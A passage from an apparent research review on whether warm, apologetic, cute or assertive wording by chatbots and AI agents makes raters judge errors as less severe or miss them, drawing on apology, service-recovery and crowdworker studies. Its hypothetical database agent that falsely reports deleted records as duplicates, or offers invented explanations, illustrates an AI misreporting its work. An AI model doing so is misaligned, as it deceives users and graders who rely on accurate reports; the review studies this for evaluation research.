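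This makes matched pairs harder to design. Leaving out the admission of fault keeps the information the same in both versions, but it also removes the part of the apology that accounted for most of the benefit in Robbennolt's studies. A null result for regret alone would therefore not show that full apologies have no effect on graders. A full apology can be tested as a separate condition, as long as the neutral version also states who was at fault.

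### Does the harm itself look smaller?

All of these results are compatible with people thinking better of the offender but judging the harm to be as bad as before. A severity score should fall only if the harm looks smaller or the grader also counts blame.

*Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) tested these possibilities against each other. It distinguished between people re-evaluating the harm and people identifying with the offender, which means feeling closer to the person who caused the harm. In each of three studies, 100 Americans read 16 stories about an act of prejudice. The offenders in the first study all had high status. One was a famous musician who had underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff. Depending on the version, she apologised and accepted full responsibility, made up the lost wages and corrected the technician's pay, did both, or did neither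 and went on planning her next tour. The researchers call the practical remedy reparation.

Participants rated how severe and how intentional the harm was, and the researchers averaged the two ratings to measure perceived harm. Participants also rated how much they liked the offender and how similar they felt to the offender, which together measured affinity. The table shows the change in points associated with an apology or with reparation.

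| Study | Apology: perceived harm | Apology: affinity | Reparation: perceived harm | Reparation: affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| 2 | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.28 | +0.32 |
| 3 | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 | −0.14 | +0.28 |

In Szanton and colleagues' studies, apologies always increased affinity but reduced perceived harm in only one study, while reparation changed both in every study. They conclude that an apology works mainly by bringing people closer to the offender, while reparation also makes people reconsider the harm.

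The conclusion is reasonable, though two non-significant results don't show that the effect is zero. Averaged across the three estimates, perceived harm fell by about 0.09 points, on a measure where average ratings ran from 3.2 to 4.1. The corresponding increase in affinity was about 0.26. An effect on harm may well exist, but one this small would seldom move an error from one severity level to the next.

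Even that small reduction may not reflect a change in perceived severity. Szanton and colleagues averaged severity with intent, so a drop in perceived intent alone would lower their harm measure. Tedeschi and colleagues found that a remorseful boy seemed less likely to have meant harm, and Darby and Schlenker (1989), in *Children's reactions to transgressions*, found that children were more likely to see damage as unintentional when the child who caused it was remorseful. Szanton and colleagues also did not test whether affinity or perceived harm explains later outcomes such as forgiveness, and they say such tests are still needed.

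Reparation makes a lower harm rating easier to justify, because the technician's loss is smaller once the musician has paid the missing wages. Recovery instructions do the same in the database example.

The third study produced a result closer to the halo effect. The researchers varied whether the offender was a stranger or a close friend of the victim, and participants rated harms by friends 0.26 points lower, a larger reduction than an apology produced in any of the studies. The study used the same measure, so participants may simply have thought that friends meant less harm. Still, the apparent effect of an existing relationship could matter for an assistant that someone has been talking to for months.

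Robbennolt asked separately how severe the injury was. In her first study, apologies did not significantly change this rating. In the second, people who received a partial apology rated their injuries as more severe than people who received none, although both groups had read the same description. She reports no reduction in severity after a full apology. This evidence is more direct than the combined measure, and it does not support the idea that apologizing makes an injury seem less severe.

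An apology might make harm look worse because people normally apologise more for worse things. Robbennolt cites work by Schlenker and Darby in which people apologised more elaborately as the consequences grew more severe. In *Rethinking Apology in Tort Litigation*, Reinders Folmer, Mascini and Leunissen (2019) asked some participants to imagine causing an accident, for instance by moving a chair just as someone was sitting down, and others to imagine being the victim. Those in the offender's role thought the incident less severe than those in the victim's role did, and offered less complete apologies than the victims wanted. If the length of an apology usually reflects how bad the offender thinks the harm was, then "I deeply regret this, and you deserved better" is some evidence that the loss was serious, but poor evidence if the agent writes the same way about a typing error.

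An apology can also change what people expect to happen next. *Japanese preference for apology* (Ohbuchi, 2017) reports a role-playing experiment with 496 adults in Japan, China and the United States. In all three countries, people accepted an apology more readily than a justification because it raised their hopes that the offender would repair the harm. Someone who receives an apology may judge the original harm correctly and still expect less of it to remain.

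This may be the more serious risk for error grading. The employee who reads the contrite report might assume that such an apologetic agent is already restoring the records, although nothing in the report supports this. A grader might make the same assumption and mark the deletion as recoverable.

### When an apology seems insincere

People who reject an apology mostly do so because they doubt that the offender means it. Japanese researchers distinguish a sincere apology, in which the offender accepts responsibility and feels guilty, from an instrumental one, made for a purpose such as avoiding punishment. Tamura describes an experiment by Hareli and Eisikovits in which people were less forgiving when they learned the offender had apologised out of pity for them rather than out of guilt or shame. In another experiment, by Hayakawa and Ogino, people thought better of an offender who looked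 guilty and said nothing than of one who apologised without seeming guilty.

Szanton and colleagues also review research in which apologies seemed more sincere when the offender sacrificed something to make them. In one economic game, an apologetic message that came with an unfair offer could provoke retaliation. When researchers reminded people how common public apologies had become, those people were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying. A chatbot's written apology comes with no facial expression and requires almost no sacrifice, so on this evidence it should have a hard time seeming sincere.

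However, people don't always discount an apology when they notice a selfish motive. Robbennolt told some participants that the cyclist had apologised knowing that a new rule kept the apology from being used in court. She told others that the cyclist had known it could be used as evidence. Participants thought the apology that could be used as evidence was less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit, but they rated the two apologies as equally sincere and adequate, and their opinions of the cyclist did not differ. Her second study gave the same result.

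Whether the reader is a victim or an onlooker may explain some of this. According to Tamura, Risen and Gilovich compared the two groups and found that victims drew little distinction between sincere and insincere apologies. Tamura suggests that people learn in childhood to answer "sorry" with "that's all right" and keep doing so as adults. The employee whose records are missing is a victim, while a paid rater is an onlooker who has no obligation to accept the apology and might be harder to placate.

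Apologies can backfire for reasons other than insincerity. Tamura reports a study by Doi and Takagi in which an apology for serious harm made victims feel worse when the person apologising had not been responsible for the harm. Ohbuchi's second experiment, with 65 male students, reproduced an earlier American finding that an apology after an ethical violation leaves people less trusting than a justification does. A reader might forgive a colleague for a careless filtering mistake but take an apology for falsified figures as confirmation that the colleague is dishonest.

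### Imagined and real apologies

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine an apology, and people are not very good at predicting how much they will value one. *How Important Is an Apology to You?* (De Cremer, Reinders Folmer and Pillutla, 2011) compared people who imagined receiving an apology with people who received one. Those who imagined it valued it more and then behaved more trustingly. Robbennolt and others used written scenarios, so the effects they measured may be larger than those after a real accident. Tamura describes an experiment on actual anger that also suggests real apologies have smaller effects. In that experiment, an apology did not change how angry people said they were, although a sincere one helped the blood pressure of hostile people recover faster.

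Raters who score a chatbot's answers are often in the same position as the participants who only imagined receiving an apology. They judge how well a user they have never met would respond to an apology for an error that did not harm the raters themselves. If they overestimate the apology's effect as those participants did, they will give it more credit than a user who lost records because of the error would.

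## Friendliness and apology after service failures, by companies and by machines

Marketing researchers call what a provider says and does after failing a customer "service recovery." They have studied it for decades with human staff and more recently with chatbots and robots. Companies can observe what customers do after a real apology, so this research doesn't have to rely on people imagining one. Researchers are usually most interested in whether customers stay satisfied and come back, which can happen even if the recovery doesn't change how serious customers think the failure was.

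### Apology and compensation

Orsingher, Valentini and De Angelis (2010) pooled 60 studies of customers' satisfaction with how companies handled their complaints. Satisfaction depended most on whether the customer got a fair outcome, such as a refund (distributive justice), and next on how considerately the company treated the customer (interactional justice). The fairness of the complaints process (procedural justice) had only a weak effect.

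An apology mostly contributes to interactional justice and a refund to distributive justice, so the ranking indirectly suggests that compensation matters more than an apology. But a customer who has just received a refund may also remember the staff as kinder, which would make the two kinds of fairness hard to separate.

Valentini, Orsingher and Polyakova (2020), in *Customers' emotions in service failure and recovery*, pooled research on emotions and concluded that money was the only tool that weakened negative ones. Clear information about how long the recovery would take and what it involved strengthened positive ones. The finding about money is a little surprising, because a cyclist's full apology made people less angry in Robbennolt's experiments. Perhaps people expect companies to apologise routinely and give them less credit for it than they would give a neighbour.

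A company may handle a failure so well that the customer is happier than if nothing had gone wrong. Marketing researchers call this the service recovery paradox. De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, pooled the existing tests and found evidence of the paradox in customers' satisfaction, but not in their intentions to buy again, their recommendations to others or their opinion of the company.

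The service recovery paradox shows why satisfaction is a poor measure of an error's severity. If a hotel loses a guest's booking and then provides a suite, the guest may rate the stay higher than an ordinary one. That rating covers the whole episode, including the suite, so reading it as a severity score would wrongly imply that the error itself was beneficial.

### Late rides and apology emails

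The largest experiment on apologies took place at the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, followed 1.5 million riders in six large American markets whose trips had arrived much later than the app predicted. They set the threshold for lateness in each city to capture about the latest 5 percent of trips, generally those at least 10 to 15 minutes late.

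The experiment tested a theory of apologies as signals. A customer who has had a late ride doesn't know whether the company is unreliable or traffic was bad, and an apology is informative only if reliable companies are more likely to make one. By Bayes' rule, the customer's belief that the company is reliable becomes

*b = ph / (ph + (1 − p)l)*

Here *p* is the customer's belief, before the apology, that the company is reliable, *h* is the probability that a reliable company would apologise, and *l* is the probability that an unreliable one would. In an invented example, *p* is 70 percent. If reliable companies apologise for 80 percent of late rides and unreliable ones for 40 percent, an apology raises the belief to 82 percent. If both always apologise, the belief stays at 70 percent. Halperin and colleagues therefore expected an apology to work better when it cost the company something,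 because an unreliable company has less to gain from paying to keep customers who will eventually leave anyway.

If the theory is right, a chatbot's apology should carry almost no information because it costs almost nothing to make. In the theory, an apology also changes only the customer's opinion of the company, not how bad the failure was, since the ride is just as late either way.

An hour after the late trip, Uber sent most riders one of seven emails, while a control group received nothing. Three contained only an apology. In the basic version, Uber acknowledged the delay and expressed regret that the trip had fallen short. In the "status" version, it also said the bad estimate was its fault, and in the "commitment" version, it told riders, "we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on." Three more combined these apologies with a $5 coupon, and the last contained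 only the coupon.

The table shows the estimated change in spending compared with riders who received no email. The estimates adjust for differences in riders' histories, and spending excludes the value of any coupons.

| Email | After 7 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Status apology | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Commitment apology | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
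| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Status apology and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Commitment apology and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

After seven days, only the coupon alone and the coupon with a basic apology had effects significant at the 5 percent level. Adding an apology to the coupon had no detectable further effect. When Halperin and colleagues pooled the results for the three apology messages, riders who received an apology without a coupon were spending significantly less by day 84 than riders who received no email.

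An earlier analysis had found that riders with very late trips went on to spend 5 to 10 percent less than similar riders who arrived on time. Even the coupon's gain of 1.5 percent makes up only 15 to 30 percent of that loss.

Riders opened only about 30 percent of the emails, so the apologies may have had more effect on the people who read them. Besides apologizing, the emails told riders that the trip had taken longer than Uber estimated, which some might not have noticed or might have forgotten within the hour. In the formula for recorded severity, a message like this raises the chance of noticing the error, which could offset some of the apology's benefit. A matched pair would have compared the apology with an email that reported the delay in neutral words.

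Halperin and colleagues also compared a coupon sent after a late ride with a $5 coupon that Uber sent at random times. Riders spent significantly more after the late-ride coupon, so it seems to have worked partly as an apology. The comparison is imperfect because riders could use the random coupon several times, but an experiment at the ride-sharing company Via had a similar result. Via's $5 coupon raised spending after a bad ride but not when sent at random, and an apology without a coupon had no significant effect.

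### Severity and repetition

Halperin and colleagues used the lateness of each trip as an objective measure of severity and found, as they had predicted, that apologies worked best after slightly late and extremely late rides. A slight delay could happen to any company, and an extreme one probably has an outside cause such as a storm. A moderate delay is the best evidence that the company itself is unreliable, so an apology can do the least to change the customer's mind.

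The curve was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only for emails that combined an apology with a coupon, so it is weak evidence about apologies alone. It still suggests that the effect of an apology need not shrink steadily as failures get worse. A grader who attributes a disastrous deletion to a freak software conflict might be more receptive to an apology than one who attributes a moderate deletion to carelessness.

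Some riders had a second or third late trip during the experiment, and Halperin and colleagues randomly chose which of them would receive another apology. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. Riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent significantly less than riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Without coupons, the repeated apologies had no significant effect.

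Halperin and colleagues attribute the harm to a broken promise. An apology implies that the company will do better, so another failure looks worse than it would have without the apology. They drew the riders for this test from the commitment group, whose emails came close to an explicit promise, so the result may apply only to apologies that promise improvement.

Chatbots often make such promises too. If the database agent apologised for deleting 200 records, promised to be more careful and then deleted another 50, an employee who had read both messages might judge the second deletion more harshly. A rater who sees only the second message would not know that the agent had broken a promise.

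### Cute assistants and the severity claim

Machines can also seem friendly before they fail. Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*, varied the appearance, voice and language style of AI assistants in tourism and hospitality. Customers were more tolerant of a failure when the assistant was cute. A cute language style is fairly close to the warm language this report examines, although an assistant can also be cute without being warm, as when a robot looks like a baby but writes in a neutral tone.

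Some of this literature makes a stronger claim, that cuteness makes software errors seem less severe. Chen, Ma and Lu (2022) repeat this claim in *Research on the Influence of Cuteness Design of Service Robot* and credit it to *Effects of Avatar Cuteness on Users' Perceptions of System Errors* (Cheng, Qiu and Pang, 2020). Chen, Ma and Lu also ran two experiments that measured both tolerance and severity, so the claim can be checked against their data.

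In the first experiment, 91 students imagined a hotel robot that failed several times to read their identity card before checking them in. Half saw a picture of a cuter robot. In the second, 87 people imagined asking a robot for a local dish and finding that it couldn't understand them. This time, the robot either spoke in a cute way or didn't.

| | Less cute | Cuter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
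| Appearance: tolerance | 3.76 | 4.36 | .004 |
| Appearance: severity | 4.77 | 4.58 | .373 |
| Speech: tolerance | 3.74 | 4.56 | .003 |
| Speech: severity | 4.67 | 4.11 | .066 |

Tolerance rose clearly in both experiments. Severity ratings fell in both, but not significantly. Chen and colleagues welcomed this result, because they had asked about severity only to confirm that the two groups were reacting to equally bad failures.

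But groups of about 45 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. Pooling the two severity differences, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about a third of a point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to a reduction of about 0.7. The data therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim. The larger difference came from the experiment on speech, which would be worth repeating with several hundred people to learn more about AI error grading.

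Customers' tolerance increased more than their severity ratings fell, which fits Chen and colleagues' definition of tolerance as overcoming negative emotions after a failure and responding constructively. People also felt more empathy for the cuter robots. This empathy doesn't lessen the practical consequences of a failure, but it statistically explained part of the increase in tolerance in the second experiment.

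In two experiments with customer-service chatbots, playful and childlike styles of cuteness both soothed customers' negative emotions, but were less effective after a severe failure. The childlike style lost less of its effect. These results fit the earlier research in which an apology helped less after serious property damage, although they don't show the curve that Halperin and colleagues found. Both patterns could be correct, because the chatbot experiments measured emotions, while Halperin and colleagues measured spending.

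If severity ratings behave like emotions, that would reassure people worried about disasters more than it would reassure a developer deciding which of several thousand minor faults to fix first.

### Robots that apologise

Choi, Mattila and Bolton, in *To Err Is Human(-oid)*, tested whether customers accept an apology from a robot. In one experiment, 205 people watched an animation of a slow, inattentive hotel check-in. The robot was either a humanoid or a more machine-like model. Afterwards it wished the customer a pleasant evening, either with or without a fairly long apology. The apology added almost no information, so the two versions differed almost only in contrition.

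Satisfaction with the humanoid robot rose from 3.58 without an apology to 4.51 with one. Satisfaction with the machine-like robot did not change significantly (3.83 without, 3.69 with). The apology also made the humanoid seem warmer, but it did not make either robot seem significantly more competent. This supports the idea that friendly wording affects judgments of warmth more than competence.

It isn't obvious which robot a text-only AI agent resembles more. The database agent, like the machine-like robot, has no face, but its fluent sentences could have come from a colleague. If people believe an apology only from something that looks human, the agent's apology should have little effect. If humanlike conversation is enough, the agent's apology could work as well as the humanoid's.

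An apology from a human colleague could make up for the machine-like robot's lack of credibility. In another experiment, with 212 people, the robot apologised first, and then a hotel employee either apologised too or only welcomed the customer. The employee's apology raised satisfaction with the machine-like robot's service from 3.42 to 4.61, but made no significant difference for the humanoid.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether an explanation helped when a restaurant robot provided slow service. In one version, the robot told customers that the area had lost power that afternoon. With the explanation, satisfaction with the humanoid robot rose from 3.59 to 5.04, and the share of people willing to return rose from 58 to 85 percent. As before, results for the machine-like robot did not improve significantly.

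The explanation gives information about the cause, so its effect is not a tone effect as defined here. A power cut is a good reason to hold the restaurant less responsible and to expect better service next time, but customers in the experiment could not check whether the power had failed. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for its error whether or not the explanation is true, and a grader who believes a false one will score the error on the wrong facts.

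Human-like design can also protect trust after an error. *Blind Trust* describes an experiment in which making a voice-operated calculator kiosk humanoid increased people's trust in it and reduced the damage that errors did to that trust. Trust is partly a prediction about future errors, so people's extra trust in the humanoid was partly a prediction based on a feature that doesn't improve its arithmetic. That could lower a severity score if the grader counts the risk of another error.

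### Which chatbot apology people choose

Large language models can produce more varied apologies than a hotel robot with a fixed script. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three kinds of chatbot error. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented an academic reference, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman named Alice, who then asked whether it would have made the same suggestions to a boy.

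For each error there were three apologies, all followed by the same correction. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory apology added a cause, such as a missed time-zone difference. The empathic apology began with "I'm so sorry" and described how the error might have affected Alice. Participants saw two at a time and picked the one they preferred.

| Error | Significant preferences |
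|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory over empathic, and both over rote |
| Invented reference | None |
| Gender bias | Empathic over explanatory and rote |

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies, then empathic ones, then rote ones. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. About 12 percent of those who rejected one complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. The explanation for the biased career advice attributed it to stereotypes in the training data, and some participants took this as a justification.

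People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while people who didn't were more likely to choose rote ones. Some people found the empathic versions patronising, grovelling or insincere. Averaging the effect of tone across raters could therefore hide opposite reactions, with some raters becoming more lenient and others harsher.

All three options contained an apology, so the experiment can't show whether apologising is better than correcting the mistake without one. It also can't show whether any of the apologies made the error seem less severe. Ashktorab and colleagues measured what they called severity by averaging participants' agreement with two statements, that they would be angry about such a mistake and that they would stop using the chatbot. They used this measure to compare the three errors, not the three apologies, and found no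 significant differences.

The empathic apologies might have made some errors look worse. The apology for the invented reference mentioned wasted time and doubts about academic honesty, which a reader might not have thought of. Asking people to rate the error's severity after each apology would have tested this and shown whether they prefer the apology that makes them judge an error most leniently.

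### When friendly or human-like design backfires

A humanlike appearance can make a robot's failure less forgivable. Choi and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine either inattentive service or a wrong order from a restaurant robot. After inattentive service, people rated a humanoid robot as less warm than a machine-like one and were somewhat less satisfied with it (2.46 against 3.05, p = .07). After a wrong order, they rated the two robots about equally. Choi and colleagues argue that people expect more warmth from a humanoid, so they mind its inattentive service more.

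Expectations also explain the results of *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022), which combined data from a telecommunications company with four experiments. When customers were already angry at the start of a chat, a more human-like chatbot made them less satisfied, lowered their opinion of the company and made them less inclined to buy from it. Customers who weren't angry didn't react this way. Crolic and colleagues concluded that people expect a more human-like chatbot to be more effective, and that angry customers react badly when it falls short.

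Many people who report AI failures are angry, for example because an agent has just deleted their data. Paid raters who read these conversations are usually calm. A friendly reply could therefore irritate the user but please the rater, and the rater's score would then be a poor guide to how the user felt.

Warm design doesn't necessarily change blame either. *Claim Success, but Blame the Bot?* (Mozafari et al., 2022) compared humanoid service robots designed to seem either warm or competent. People tended to credit themselves when the service succeeded and blame others when it failed, regardless of the robot's design. However, having a human employee step in to fix the problem reduced the consequences of the failure only for the warm robot. The study compared two appealing designs, so it can't show how either would do against a neutral one.

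The same limitation applies to an experiment in which a service failure disappointed customers more when the customer-service avatar looked competent than when it looked warm. The warm avatar might have reduced disappointment, or the competent one might have increased it by raising expectations. The experiment would need a third, neutral avatar to separate these explanations.

Cuteness can increase blame when a machine acts on its own. In *From Cute to Incompetent*, Messer, Pape and colleagues showed people cars with either an ordinary front or a "baby-faced" one, which had large headlights and a small grille, and asked how responsible the car was for an accident. People held the baby-faced car less responsible than the ordinary one when it was partly automated, but more responsible when it was fully autonomous.

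Messer and colleagues found that a baby-faced design made a partly automated car seem more benevolent, but made a self-driving car seem less benevolent and less capable. People may find a childlike look charming when a person supervises the machine, but worrying when the machine makes its own decisions. Similarly, a childlike or overly sweet message might earn leniency for a chatbot that only drafts text, but count against an agent with permission to delete customer records.

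Cuteness was also a disadvantage in sales advice. *Avatar design of virtual salespeople* (2021) examined cases where a virtual salesperson's recommendation conflicted with those of other customers. Avatars that gave customers a stronger sense of dealing with a social being reduced the negative effect of this conflict, but only when the avatars were not very cute. Because the study involved a disagreement rather than a proven error, the result is more relevant to whether people believe an assistant than to how severely they judge its mistakes.

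### What these outcomes reveal about severity

If a friendly message made a failure seem less severe, customers would probably be more satisfied and more willing to return. But higher satisfaction doesn't show that the failure seemed less severe, because a friendly message can raise satisfaction in several other ways. The table lists the main alternative explanations for each outcome.

| Outcome | What else could change it | Support for a claim about severity |
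|---|---|---|
| Spending or reuse | Price, habit, a lack of alternatives | Very weak |
| Satisfaction | The recovery itself, a pleasant exchange | Weak |
| Tolerance and emotions | Sympathy, low expectations | Weak |
| Trust | Beliefs about future errors | Some, if the score counts future risk |
| Responsibility | Beliefs about intent and ability | None about harm, but direct evidence about blame |
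| Choice between apologies | Information, length, style | None |
| Rated severity | How the question defines severity | Direct |

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are the only ones here that asked people to rate severity separately under more and less friendly designs. They also show that measuring tolerance in place of severity can be misleading. Cuteness had a clear effect on tolerance in both experiments, so someone who measured only tolerance might have concluded that people took the failures less seriously.

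The effect of an apology also depends on the type of outcome. Halperin and colleagues describe an experiment by Abeler and colleagues (2010) on an auction website, where an apology was more effective than money at improving customers' ratings of the seller, the opposite of the result for Uber's riders. Halperin and colleagues suggest two reasons. Changing a rating costs the customer almost nothing, whereas taking another ride costs money. The seller also offered the money in exchange for a better rating, which may have looked like a bribe.

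Scoring an AI output is much more like rating a seller than like paying for another ride, because a rater loses nothing by lowering a severity score half a point when the agent seems sorry. That Uber's apologies did not increase spending is therefore weak evidence that apologies leave graders' scores unchanged.

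## Errors that go unnoticed in friendly or confident answers

People reading a chatbot's answer often don't know that something is wrong with it, whereas someone whose ride came fifteen minutes late does. Suppose the database agent had cheerfully reported that every record it removed was a duplicate, instead of admitting the deletion. A grader would have to discover that this was false before judging how severe the error was. A grader who missed the error would score its severity as zero, which is a much larger distortion than leniently lowering a 6 to a 5.

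*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that chatbot errors are easy to miss because language models state invented content in the same fluent, often confident language as true content.

Some experiments ask people how credible an answer seems, some record whether people adopt a wrong answer, and a few ask people to mark the errors. Only the last kind measures detection in the strict sense, because a reader can find a claim slightly doubtful without deciding that it is wrong.

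### False health claims from a conversational chatbot

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people trust misinformation. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each submitted one question from a list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

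Participants found false information more credible when it was written in a more conversational style, even when the claim was absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made this belief less active, so people lost a reason for distrust. Whether a machine can detect emotions has little to do with whether ginger cures cancer, but distrust based on a bad reason can still protect someone from a false claim.

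The experiment also varied whether and how people could check the answer. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that they could click to check the answer, or one that they had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the option used it. People who already had doubts may have been more likely to click the optional button, so the compulsory one is a better test of whether checking itself reduces trust.

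Because everyone received false information, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more trusting in general. Either change would lead a grader to miss errors, but a more trusting grader would also mark fewer correct answers as wrong, which would be a partial benefit.

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received passages on general-knowledge topics as an encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot reply that appeared on the screen as if being typed, or as speech from a voice assistant. The content was the same in each format. Half the passages were accurate, and the rest contained factual mistakes or internal contradictions.

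In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones when they listened to the voice assistant than when they read the encyclopedia. People who used the text chatbot did significantly worse than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment (p = .029) but not in the first (p = .212).

Participants felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they saw the chatbot than when they saw the encyclopedia, and those who felt this more strongly rated the information as more credible. Participants did not report putting in less mental effort with the chatbot. This is weak evidence against the idea that a conversational style makes information seem more credible by discouraging careful reading, though people may misjudge their own effort.

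Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people two true and two false health texts, laid out as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. One false text promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80 percent of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Both the ChatGPT and forum formats made the false texts seem more credible. The forum result suggests that a conversational layout can have this effect without any mention of AI. But the experiment used only two false texts, and neither it nor those of Anderl and colleagues varied how friendly the wording was.

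### What crowdworkers missed in assertive answers

An earlier study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), asked people to mark errors directly. It had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and varied their style with system prompts, which are instructions that the reader of the answer doesn't see. One prompt told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two others asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no style instruction.

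Crowdworkers then checked 1,500 outputs for several kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues instructed them to look claims up on Wikipedia or Google when checking for factual errors. Because the prompts might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers annotated a subset of 300 outputs for each error type themselves to estimate the true rates.

| Style instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the authors |
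|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The styles rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The assertive answers contained the most factual errors, but a developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that these answers had the fewest.

Dividing the crowdworkers' rate by the authors' rate gives a rough estimate of the share of errors crowdworkers detected: 57 percent for cautious answers, 21 percent for the baseline and 9 percent for assertive ones. The real shares could be lower, because crowdworkers may also have marked correct statements as false. Hesitant wording might encourage such false alarms, which would inflate the figure for cautious answers the most. The authors' annotations are also an imperfect standard, because they covered only part of the material and, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, are not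 strictly unbiased.

Combining annotations can also hide errors. Hosking and colleagues collected several annotations of each output and took the most common answer, so an error that only one of four crowdworkers noticed would usually be missing from the combined result.

Each prompt produced new content, so the outputs were not matched pairs. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. Their errors may have been easier to spot, which would explain some of the difference in detection.

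Unlike some other changes of style, using simple rather than complex language did not significantly affect the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors (5.1 percent for simple answers and 4.4 percent for complex ones). The authors, however, found more errors in the simple answers (25.0 percent) than in the complex ones (18.6 percent).

### How much carries over to warmth

An assertive answer suggests that the writer knows the subject, while a warm one suggests that the writer means well. These impressions roughly match the separate judgments of competence and warmth that Fiske, Cuddy and Glick described. Knowledge is a good reason to believe someone's facts, but good intentions are only a reason to think that someone isn't lying, and an honest writer can still be mistaken. On this reasoning, warmth should hide errors less effectively than assertiveness does.

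The assertive answers may also have been warmer. With a system prompt to be assertive, Llama 2 answered a question about making sloe gin by praising the drink and saying it would be "delighted" to guide the user. Hosking and colleagues also measured assertiveness indirectly, using software that classifies text as positive or negative in sentiment. Some of the effect they found could therefore come from friendliness, and there is no way to separate the two in their data.

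Another of their experiments is easier to apply to warmth. Crowdworkers were sometimes shown an answer that belonged to a different question, and they marked more factual errors in it, even though an irrelevant answer isn't necessarily false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first form a general opinion of an answer and then let it influence their judgment of each type of error. This looks like a halo effect on a yes-or-no factual judgment, which is much closer to error grading than liking or disliking an instructor's accent is. A good impression might likewise lead people to mark fewer errors, though Hosking and colleagues did not test this.

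Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to isolating warmth because their warm and neutral answers were close to matched pairs. They generated neutral answers to six difficult questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Their warm chatbot then rewrote each answer with emotional words and emojis, and they made every warm answer open with "Amazing question!" and end with an offer to explore the topic further.

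The 199 participants answered the multiple-choice questions while seeing either the warm or the neutral chatbot's answer. Each chatbot gave three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | +0.72 | .030 |
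| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | +0.66 | .057 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Opening any non-AI web page | −0.59 | .502 |

An effect of 0.72 log odds roughly doubles the odds. Someone with a 50 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67 percent chance of accepting it from the warm one.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect for right answers is almost the same size, so the simplest reading is that people agreed somewhat more with the warm chatbot whether or not it was right. That would still lead graders to miss errors, but it would not mean that warmth is especially persuasive when an answer is false.

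People agreed more with wrong answers when the wording was warm, but they did not become significantly less accurate. Each question had three wrong options, so some of the people swayed by warmth might otherwise have picked a different wrong one, which would leave their accuracy unchanged. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues think it influenced them afterwards, when they had to choose between sources that disagreed. If so, telling raters to look things up would not fully protect them. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it as a reason for distrust.

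This is the best direct evidence on warmth and unnoticed errors, but it is not strong. A p-value of .030 is unremarkable in a study that tested many relationships. The analysis also adjusted for how confident participants felt and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot, and warmth might have changed both. On the other hand, participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so a comparison with a curt chatbot might have produced a larger effect.

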